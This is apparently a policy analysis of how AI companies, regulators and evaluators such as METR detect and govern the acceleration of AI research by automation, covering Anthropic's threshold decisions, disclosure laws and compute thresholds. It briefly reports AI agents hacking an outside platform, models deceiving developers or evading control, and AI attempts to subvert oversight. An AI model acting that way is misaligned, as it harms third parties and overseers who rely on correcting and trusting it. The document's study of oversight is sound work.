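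Mowshowitz agrees that the outlook is grim but changed his views only slightly, because OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying much the same for months. He finds it stranger that so many people were surprised, including METR's own team, which had not expected substantial acceleration. If he is right about the team's expectations, METR was not just confirming what it already believed.

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) is much more sceptical. It says METR has close ties to the AI industry and that its report was "commissioned" by Anthropic, which was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. METR took no payment, so "commissioned" is misleading, but Anthropic did have a commercial interest. Anthropic also decided which requests to grant and what to redact, and either decision could have skewed the evidence. This criticism applies mainly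 to the question of what caused the faster progress, where readers rely most on evidence they can't see.

But not all of Anthropic's interests favour a high estimate. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the industry to slow down, and evidence of a rapid speed-up could bring regulation. Chan and Huamani report that METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with private data and found that the public version understated the acceleration. A company that only wanted to impress investors would presumably have overstated it.

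Salvaggio also objects that the benchmarks cover work with answers a computer can check, which is the kind of work reinforcement learning improves most directly. This limits the trend's scope but doesn't refute it, because METR claims a doubling only for well-specified tasks and warns that progress on messier work may not have accelerated. The objection would be stronger if most of the improvement in new models depended on messy work, but nobody has published a measurement of that.

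Salvaggio cites Kirgis and colleagues, who found that AI agents fail at open-ended research. That failure is a better argument against the extrapolation than against METR's findings. Agents that implement ideas quickly could double a company's pace even if people still chose all the ideas. For the pace to keep rising, AI would eventually have to take over more of the choosing. METR agrees that AI can't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life", early indications that this could change soon.

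*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from real work to challenge the extrapolation. Projecting METR's time horizons forward with index scores gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for tasks inside the company (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Comparing similar models reduces the ratios to 33 and 41. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

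These figures are a good reason not to convert index points into months of autonomous research. They are weaker evidence about Anthropic, which has not published comparable data. Naam calls that omission irresponsible. The figures also measure how much AI can do alone, so people who break their work into short tasks and check the results could still be working much faster with AI.

Extrapolating automation itself is also risky, because Claude probably took over the easiest tasks first, and the remaining ones could take longer. Mowshowitz cites a projection by Benjamin Todd that Claude will lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could come close to doing all of it by the end of that year. The projection extends a rise from under 1% to 26% over six months. Cotra's forecast has a similar weakness, because it requires AI's help to grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of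 finding new ideas, and a single year at twice the old rate is too short to establish that.

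## Company thresholds for automated AI research

A threshold ties a measurement to an action that a company has promised to take. To judge a threshold, a reader needs to know what the company measures, what baseline it uses, who decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and what it must then do. A weakness in any of these can make the promise ineffective. For example, a company that can choose the baseline after seeing the data may never have to act, however strict the promised action is.

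### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary framework that it has rewritten several times. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated research. Either Anthropic's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic did not think Claude Mythos 5.2 was close to replacing its researchers, so the acceleration test matters more for now.

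That test has two conditions. One is that Anthropic must observe or expect progress at double the earlier rate, which it defines as two years of baseline progress in one year. In its example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain overall. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain.

The new rate must be double the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be double the rate that Anthropic would now expect without such help. Suppose the fastest earlier rate was 15 index points a year, but progress without such help would by now have slowed to 12. A current rate of 26 points would be more than double 12 but less than double 15, so Anthropic would not meet the condition.

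Anthropic revised the wording in July partly to settle cases like this. It decided that the threshold is not crossed if AI only keeps progress from slowing, because the trend might then continue without getting steeper. The threshold is meant to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic acknowledges has been difficult to turn into a workable test.

The other condition is that automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, compute or general productivity, and a continuation of the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. "Plausibly" is a low bar, since someone who gave AI only a 30% chance of being the main cause could still call that explanation plausible. In practice, whether the threshold is met therefore depends mostly on the measured or expected speed-up.

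Crossing the threshold does not stop development. Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI-development activity and have AI search the logs for threats from people or AI systems. It also plans to test Claude's behaviour more systematically and to have internal testers who can find more ways round its safeguards than outside bug hunters can. At least one outside reviewer must examine any risk report that covers a model past the threshold and has significant redactions.

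Anthropic promises to delay development only in some situations, including when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model and it cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a stricter earlier policy, under which the company would stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, partly because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors raced ahead.

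Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also a co-founder, approve each risk report and have the final say on whether its assessment is adequate. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The board and the trust need to approve the report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

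### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level when, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each one a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" when it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this by either a superhuman research agent or several months in which each new model generation takes a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024.

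Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 also has two levels. One is a substantial acceleration of AI progress over historical rates, and the other is the ability to automate, at comparable cost, the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. Because these companies' wordings date from 2025, they are a more reliable guide to how the companies' approaches differed than to what each company promises at the end of 2026.

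| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Pace of AI progress, or ability to replace all research staff | Help to each researcher (High); full automation or a fivefold pace (Critical) | Pace of AI progress, or ability to replace a research team |
| Baseline | Fastest sustained rate without significant AI help, and the rate expected without it | 2024 | Historical rates |
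| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal safety councils |
| What follows | Security, logging and testing projects, and outside review of heavily redacted reports | Stronger security at High; a halt at Critical until safeguards exist | Stronger security |

The same speed-up could therefore meet one company's threshold but not another's. A company working at about twice its old pace would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind could decide either way, because its policy doesn't put a number on "substantial". OpenAI's threshold is the highest and carries the strongest consequence, a halt, so a company could spend a long time past Anthropic's threshold without reaching OpenAI's.

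### The threshold in use

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR considered the survey weak evidence and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Even if all 16 had answered no, the sample was so small that the true share of staff who would say yes could have been as high as 17%.

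METR also objected that Anthropic's argument had overlooked that a large acceleration could happen before full automation. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any key field.

The August report described the situation on 15 July, a week after the current wording of the threshold took effect. Its public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) described this as research not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Under the July wording, that comparison would not be enough to determine whether the threshold had been met.

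The private version was less certain. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

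In November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold, which METR treats as an early warning. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The dispute was therefore mainly about how to describe a borderline result.

Anthropic changed its position within days in the filings for its initial public offering. On 2 November it said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November Anthropic said it had decided that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, said that the model itself had not met the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. The statements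 of 9 and 10 November are compatible because a company can expect its next models to bring a doubling that its current model has not.

Zinner found no separate announcement of the decision in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Outsiders also had little way to check the decision. The filing didn't specify which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when, and the material that Anthropic kept METR from publishing included the company's forecasts for future models.

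### Why a result near the line could support every verdict

If Anthropic's estimate of 1.97 was as uncertain as METR's later estimate from Anthropic's capability index, which had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the chance that the true speed-up exceeded 2 would be about 46%. It would be somewhat lower if Anthropic was right that its estimate was more likely too high. It would therefore be accurate to describe the central estimate as "less than 2" while saying that the true speed-up was "plausibly more than 2". With this much uncertainty, the estimate would have to fall to about 1.6 before the chance of exceeding 2 dropped to 10%, or rise to about 2.5 before it reached 90%.

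Anthropic's official answer changed from no to yes in three months, but the estimates barely moved. The leading indicator implied 1.97 in July, and in October METR's overall estimate was about 2 and its index estimate was 1.9. These measures are not directly comparable, so they could hide a real increase. Still, the most visible change was in the basis for the decision, which shifted from the acceleration seen so far to the acceleration expected next.

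Under the policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold by observing a doubling or by expecting one, and it can choose when a forecast is firm enough to count. There is good reason to include forecasts, since test scores are lagging indicators. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2 November filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. But if a forecast can settle the question, the company's discretion matters more and outsiders have even less to check.

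This design is poorly suited to a sharp threshold. The measured quantity is noisy, the result depends on the choice of baseline, and the company that has to act on the result also decides it. Anthropic did eventually declare the threshold met, which is evidence against the most cynical view of its incentives. But the declaration had relatively minor consequences for the company, since it did not have to stop anything. A company might judge a borderline result differently if crossing the threshold meant halting a training run.

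A more precise definition would not necessarily be better. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes a researcher who thinks that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the abstract risk of an intelligence explosion. The paper also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have published measures of automation without saying what levels would make them limit their work.

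### Remedies and their costs

A company could commit to acting once the probability that it has crossed a threshold reaches a set level. If failing to act after a crossing would do ten times as much harm as taking precautions unnecessarily, and the precautions would prevent that harm, the company should act at a probability of 10%. Less disruptive precautions such as better logs could start at a low probability, while a halt would need a higher one.

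A 20% trigger would also give the company a reason to measure better. With the uncertainty assumed above, it would have to act at an estimate of about 1.75. If it halved that uncertainty, it could wait until about 1.87. Under Anthropic's current wording, greater uncertainty instead makes it easier to say that the company has not clearly crossed the line. The trigger would cause more false alarms, and the company could still skew its probabilities. Publishing them would at least let outsiders compare a series of forecasts with what later happened.

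Fixing the measurement before the next results arrive would limit Anthropic's discretion more directly. The company could name the index, the models to include, the baseline dates and the statistical method. The wide spread of METR's estimates shows how much these choices matter. But a fixed measurement can become obsolete, and a company that knows the test can train its models to do well or badly on it.

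Anthropic moved away from fixed tests in October 2024 because they could miss new risks or be too cautious. The essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also defends flexibility because AI changes fast, though it accepts that vague policies leave room for motivated reasoning. It suggests judging each revision on its merits, so that good policies are hard to change for bad reasons. One compromise would be to fix the method for six months at a time and publish results under both the old and new definitions after any revision. Readers of the August report could then have seen whether the July revision affected the verdict.

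An outside body could make the decision instead. Anthropic says it would probably be best for third parties to judge all leading developers' safety arguments. Under its current policy, outside reviewers comment on the company's decision but cannot overrule it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the Trust had not requested one for the August report, although METR reviewed parts of it anyway.

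The terms of those reviews varied. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR saw far more data for its review of the section on automated research, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not public.

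An outside decision-maker would need permanent access to the company's data and freedom from any such veto. METR's separate assessment of acceleration took 11 weeks, while Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days of receiving a report. Few organisations have the expertise, and a reviewer that depends on the company for future access may hesitate to anger it. Outside judgement would reduce the conflict of interest but not the measurement error. METR's researchers reached only a tentative view on whether the July models had crossed the threshold.

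### Thresholds that do not measure acceleration

Companies could also add thresholds that are easier to measure. Anthropic raises this possibility in its policy, with less demanding precautions for earlier thresholds. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, April 2025) had proposed two thresholds after a two-day workshop with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking.

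A company reaches Threshold One when AI agents automate most of its internal research and engineering. The test is whether giving up agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, the company should understand the safety-critical details of how it trains and tests its models, and be able to detect agents misusing its computing power. The indicators include how much code agents write on their own, whether they can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff think the agents are.

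Threshold One is easier to assess than Anthropic's threshold. Giving up AI would divide researchers' useful work by the labour uplift, and losing half the staff would divide it by about two. A company has therefore crossed Threshold One if its uplift is above roughly 2, whatever the value of experiment compute. Thomas Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code output is above 2, and Anthropic's staff reported fourfold and later 12-fold gains. Unless these figures are badly inflated, Anthropic had probably crossed Threshold One by mid-2026.

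Threshold Two may be much further off. A company reaches it when agents could quickly, for example within a year, improve themselves or other AI systems to catastrophic capabilities, meaning the ability to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. They would have to do this with little human help and less than 100 times the compute used to train frontier models at the time. By then, the company should quickly tell its government about new catastrophic risks and be able to stop anyone, including its own AI systems, from stealing its software.

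Clymer and colleagues suggest three indicators for Threshold Two: the pace of algorithmic progress, controlled trials of how much agents help staff, and improvement on tests of dangerous abilities. They do not propose a specific metric, because they think the evidence needed is too varied to specify in advance. They also call both thresholds communication tools, not triggers for action, so the proposal leaves open who would decide and what would happen if a company ignored a threshold.

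They thought growing automation was unlikely to surprise developers. That may be right about automation, which developers can see in their code and daily work. It is less reassuring about acceleration, because Anthropic admitted noticing one only afterwards. They also warned that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, so a threshold that gives only a few months' notice would be of limited use for the slowest precautions.

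Dario Amodei's 2026 proposal for pacing AI development includes capability checkpoints. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* groups these with proposals to cap the compute used for capabilities research and to require companies to wait before using a new model for AI research.

If a checkpoint is a level on a capability index, a company can tell when it has reached that level without measuring its rate of progress. At the old rate of 14 points a year, an error of 3 points in a model's score would misplace the crossing by about two and a half months, while detecting that the rate had doubled could take about a year. Checkpoints 14 points apart would come once a year at the old rate and every six months at twice that rate. If the company had to complete certain safety work before passing each checkpoint, that work would limit its pace even if people disagreed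 about whether progress had accelerated.

The drawback is that someone has to choose the levels before knowing which will be dangerous, and the score may be a poor measure of the ability that matters most. Revisions to the index could also move a model across a threshold. A checkpoint that stops one company while its competitors continue would have the same problem that led Anthropic to drop its earlier pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the share-offering document that Anthropic will embed outside evaluators on its own but will adopt the rest of the pacing plan only if the whole industry does.

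## What governments and the public can see

When Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for accelerating research, no law gave any government regular access to the figures behind the decision. Governments have a legal right to some information and get some by agreement. For the rest, they depend on what companies volunteer, as the public does.

| Indicator | The company | An invited evaluator | A regulator | The public |
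|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of released models | Before release | Before release, by agreement | At release; California and the EU also require reports on risk | At release; anyone with access can run tests |
| Scores of internal models | As soon as it tests them | METR once, over 11 weeks, by invitation | No regular right to scores; California gets summaries of risk assessments, usually quarterly | Occasionally, if the company volunteers them |
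| Pretraining loss | Throughout each run | By invitation | No regular report | Once each from OpenAI and Anthropic, voluntarily |
| Training compute | Throughout each run | METR, by invitation | The EU gets notice of models above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Mostly outside estimates |
| Division of compute between uses | Continuously | By invitation | No regular report | One week of July 2026 from Anthropic, voluntarily |
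| AI's share of research | Whenever it chooses to measure | By invitation | No regular report | A few voluntary disclosures |
| Model-given training scores and human checks on them | From training logs | By invitation | The EU can get a description of training methods, without shares | Occasional technical papers |
| Serious incidents | As they happen | By invitation | Within 15 days in California | Press reports, and yearly state summaries from 2027 |
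| Total spending and staff | Continuously | By invitation | Regular filings, if the company's shares trade publicly | The same filings, and outside estimates |

The rows on internal models, the division of compute and AI's share of research matter most for spotting an acceleration, but regulators have almost no regular access to this information. Toner and colleagues warn that research could speed up enormously in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems begin operating outside the company. Faster research could also widen the gap between internal and public models, so outsiders would know least during an acceleration, when they most need the information.

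In December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave the public a rare look at internal models by reporting the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before post-training. Companies often express this loss as perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's uncertainty about the next token is, on average, the same as in a choice among eight equally likely tokens. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was responding to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had published OpenAI's trend in November and proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss.

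Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, according to 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The public therefore learned of the August model three to four months after its date on the chart. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

Loss is available earlier than a finished model's test scores, and Kaplan notes that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, so that stage of training could begin to improve much faster while the loss curve stayed on trend. Companies' loss curves are also comparable only if they measure loss on the same text, and neither company is required to publish its next data point.

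### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, comes closest to covering internal models. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained or started training a "frontier model" and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from its own use of its models. Each must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, which the public does not get, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

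SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition does not cover faster research, so a company could report a low risk each quarter while its rate of progress doubled, and still comply. It does not have to disclose how much of its research AI does, how fast its models are improving, or how much of their training was graded by other models. It would have to honour an acceleration threshold included in its framework, but it can keep such a threshold in a separate voluntary policy.

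The duty to report incidents is also narrow, covering only certain deaths and injuries, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's agents hacking an outside platform, and that the law's author, Senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake. Winshell (2025) describes in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* how the law lost safety and liability provisions before it passed.

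As amended, New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law and is due to take effect in January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. Its reporting duties also concern the risks of particular models, but do not cover research automation, the pace of progress or machine evaluation. Illinois has passed a similar law. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, groups the three states' laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

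AEI considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues similarly that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed if they wait, so SB 53 tries to produce evidence for later decisions. That is a good argument for disclosure, but a series of reports on individual models' risks can't show a change in pace unless companies report the same measurements each time. The Carnegie report lists recursive self-improvement among the challenges California still has to address.

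California may soon go further. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, a November 2026 statement from the governor, recommends independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It also calls for transparency into automated AI research and for state power to cap recursive self-improvement. These are proposals, but the state has begun to build the profession that would carry out the checks. *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes new legislation to certify independent verifiers and set standards for AI auditors. According to de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*, the register of auditors does not have to be fully running until January 2029.

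The EU's AI Act lets regulators see more of how a company trains a model. A company must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the Act's compute threshold. It must also assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, report serious incidents, and document its training methods and compute. The Commission's AI Office can request these documents. The Commission can also demand access to a model to evaluate it, and has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

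A voluntary code of practice explains how companies can comply with the Act. Signatories must always assess four risks, including loss of control, and the capabilities they should consider include the ability to automate AI research. They also estimate when they expect to have a model beyond the highest risk tier their models have reached. This is the closest any of these rules comes to covering the speed of progress, and successive estimates would show whether a company's expected dates kept moving earlier. But the code does not require regular figures on AI's share of research or on past progress. A company could mention model graders when describing its training methods without giving their share of the scores. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models placed on the EU market, so they largely exclude models that a company uses only for its own research.

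The United States has no comparable federal duty. A 2023 order by President Biden required companies to report on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Congress is now debating whether a federal law should override state laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the five elements that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants in any such law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and measures to pace frontier development. Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and Mowshowitz agrees.

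Of the five, embedded evaluators would improve detection the most. They could track the same measurements each month, and they would learn of a new internal model about when the company's staff did. A speed limit would need such measurements anyway, since nobody can enforce a limit on a quantity that only the company measures.

### What compute thresholds miss

Lawmakers used training compute to decide which models to cover because a company can estimate it before training starts and it is harder to manipulate than a test score. But compute is an imperfect proxy for capability because better software changes how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

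According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He added that many used far fewer and that people have often overestimated the figure. According to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, the count includes post-training. This rules out the simplest way to reconcile the figure with the laws, which is to suppose that reinforcement learning took the models over the threshold.

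| Rules | Threshold | A model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Data on automation, pace or machine evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup>, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Outside the definition | None required |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10<sup>26</sup> | Outside the definition | None required |
| EU, AI Act and code | More than 10<sup>25</sup>, including the generation of synthetic training data | Inside, if the company places it on the EU market | Research ability counts in risk assessment; estimated dates for new risk tiers; no regular figures |
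| US federal law | None | No duty | None required |

Most of the year's Claude models therefore fall outside California's and New York's definitions of a frontier model. Anthropic itself is probably still covered by California's SB 53, which applies to a company once it has trained or begun to train one model above the threshold. A commenter on backslashN's thread points out that the Mythos and Fable models could have used more compute than that without contradicting McCandlish's statement. Anthropic would then have to publish a framework and send summaries to the state, but the law would not require those documents to cover its smaller models. That matters for research automation because a cheap internal model, with staff running thousands of copies, may do more of the research than an expensive one.

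The EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> is ten times lower and would catch many of these models, though some that used "fewer than 10<sup>26</sup>" may fall below it too. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk, so the EU does not depend on compute alone. California's remedy is slower. From 2027, its Department of Technology must review the definitions each year and recommend changes to the legislature.

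A lower threshold helps only for a while. If better training algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance threefold a year, as MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 2026 will need 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> a year later. It will drop below the EU's threshold after about two years, or about one year if software progress doubles in speed. A software-driven acceleration would therefore make a fixed threshold obsolete just as the models below it became more dangerous.

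backslashN worries about the same problem in proposals for international agreements, some of which assume that inspectors can find every dangerous project by monitoring large computing clusters. A reasonable defence is that even efficient companies need a great deal of compute for experiments. If the final training run accounts for a tenth of a company's research compute, as one estimate put it for OpenAI in 2024, a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations comes from a programme that used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. A law could set its threshold on that larger quantity, which would also cover the experiments that AI agents run. The company would have to report compute for the whole business, so a small change in a single training run could no longer take it outside the law.

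### Government testing institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models and works with developers under agreements such as its research memorandum with Google DeepMind. It can measure what a model does in its tests, such as how well it writes code or attacks a computer network. The institute needs a company's own records to learn how much of the company's research is done by AI, and an agreement to test a model doesn't necessarily include those records.

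The institute needs no permission to test open-weight models. It found that two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. These comparisons are useful because a government can repeat them whenever it likes, but a narrowing gap could mean either that open-weight developers sped up or that the leading companies slowed down. The comparisons also include only released closed models. If the leading companies' best internal models are another three months ahead, the full gap is seven to ten months.

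In its November 2026 primer, AISI discusses what evidence would help governments and the public track research automation. It gives two reasons for concern. Faster progress could outpace the ability to measure capabilities, assess risks, and develop and test safeguards. As AI systems do more of the research, each generation also has more influence on the next.

Assessing the first concern requires evidence about how quickly internal models improve and how long it takes to test a model and build safeguards for it. If a company trains a stronger model every two months and a proper assessment takes three months, the company will have replaced each model before its assessment is finished. Assessing the second concern requires evidence about who does the work, such as AI's share of research tasks, the decisions that people still make, and the source of the scores used in training. A testing institute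 can supply part of the evidence about speed on its own, but almost none of the evidence about who does the work.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, under its earlier name, for access to major models before and after release. Its work concentrates on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Tests for such risks could reveal a sudden rise in a dangerous ability without showing whether research had accelerated.

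An institute that relies on voluntary access also has to keep companies willing to cooperate. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the UK institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder. A company may be more candid with researchers who can't fine it. But voluntary access is least dependable when a model is worrying, because the company can decline to share it or delay until the result no longer matters.

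### Filings, subpoenas and staff

Some information reaches the public through laws that aren't about AI, such as securities law. Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold appeared in the documents for its share offering because companies must warn investors about important risks. After listing, a company publishes accounts every quarter, and investors can sue over false statements. But these documents are written for investors, so they describe what could affect the value of the shares, often in long lists of things that "may" happen. A reader can't easily tell a routine warning from an urgent one.

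Financial accounts are more useful for tracking the inputs to research. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If spending stays on that trend while models improve faster, extra chips are less likely to explain the faster improvement. But the total doesn't separate spending on training models, serving customers and running agents for Anthropic's researchers.

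Prosecutors, regulators and congressional committees can subpoena emails, internal forecasts and testimony that no regular report contains. They usually need an investigation to justify a subpoena and have to know what to ask for, so subpoenas are more useful when officials already suspect something. The company can contest the scope in court, and much of what it hands over may stay confidential.

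Staff could warn the authorities much sooner. SB 53 protects employees who tell the authorities about a violation of the law or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but it covers only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A research engineer who noticed that the company's pace of progress had doubled might not be covered, and the doubling would not in itself be a violation or a specific danger. Lawmakers who wanted such warnings could extend the protection to all technical staff and to reports of false statements about research automation.

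The remaining evidence comes from traces such as job advertisements, chip purchases and release dates. Chan and colleagues recommend that independent researchers start with headcount and the distribution of compute, which they can partly estimate from public sources. Each trace is easy to misread on its own. For example, a company might release a model every four months, each 5 index points better than the last. If it switches to releasing one every two months, each 2.5 points better, it will look twice as busy but progress at the same rate. Traces are more informative together. If scores rise faster while hiring and chip purchases stay on trend, software has probably improved faster, although the cause could be a new training method that people invented.

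### Why companies might misstate their speed

Motives other than selling coding agents and avoiding regulation could also distort a company's figures. A high figure can impress investors and recruits, or help a chief executive who wants the whole industry to slow down. But it could trigger the company's own threshold, show competitors which methods are working, or become evidence in court that the company knew about a danger.

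METR found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report showed less acceleration than the private data. This is the only direct comparison, so it can't establish that companies generally understate acceleration. Whether they understate or overstate it probably depends on what the figure is for. Outsiders could look for such differences by comparing what a company tells investors about its researchers' productivity with what it tells a safety regulator in the same quarter. A large difference would justify a closer look, though it would not show which figure was wrong.

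Current penalties do little to discourage misstatements. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic spends that much on compute in about 13 minutes. A damaged reputation or an investor lawsuit would cost the company far more.

### Proposals for disclosure

In a paper from the research organisation GovAI, Chan and colleagues want governments to collect four measures in confidence: the use of AI in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI systems to subvert oversight, the distribution of compute, and capital's share of research spending. The first two are more informative together. If AI takes part in more of a company's high-stakes decisions while attempts to subvert oversight also rise, the company has a more serious problem than either measure alone would indicate.

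The proposal to publish only industry-wide totals answers part of the objection about trade secrets, but totals work poorly for an industry with so few leading companies. If one of five equally weighted companies doubles its pace and the others don't change, the average rises by only 20%. If the total covers only two companies, each could subtract its own figure and learn its competitor's. A regulator would need to see each company's data and could release the total to the public.

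*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and that an independent auditor check the figures. In its example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for other research. The paper also proposes that companies then shift compute away from capabilities research, but the disclosure would be valuable even without that step.

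The longer version by Dean and Larsen (2026) begins with a database that accounts for every hour of chip time. Each entry records details such as the type of work, the user, the model and the kind of chip. The most useful entries for detecting automation would be those for internal inference, meaning models run for the company's own staff. If internal inference's share of chip time grew quickly while the number of researchers stayed flat, AI would probably be doing more of the research.

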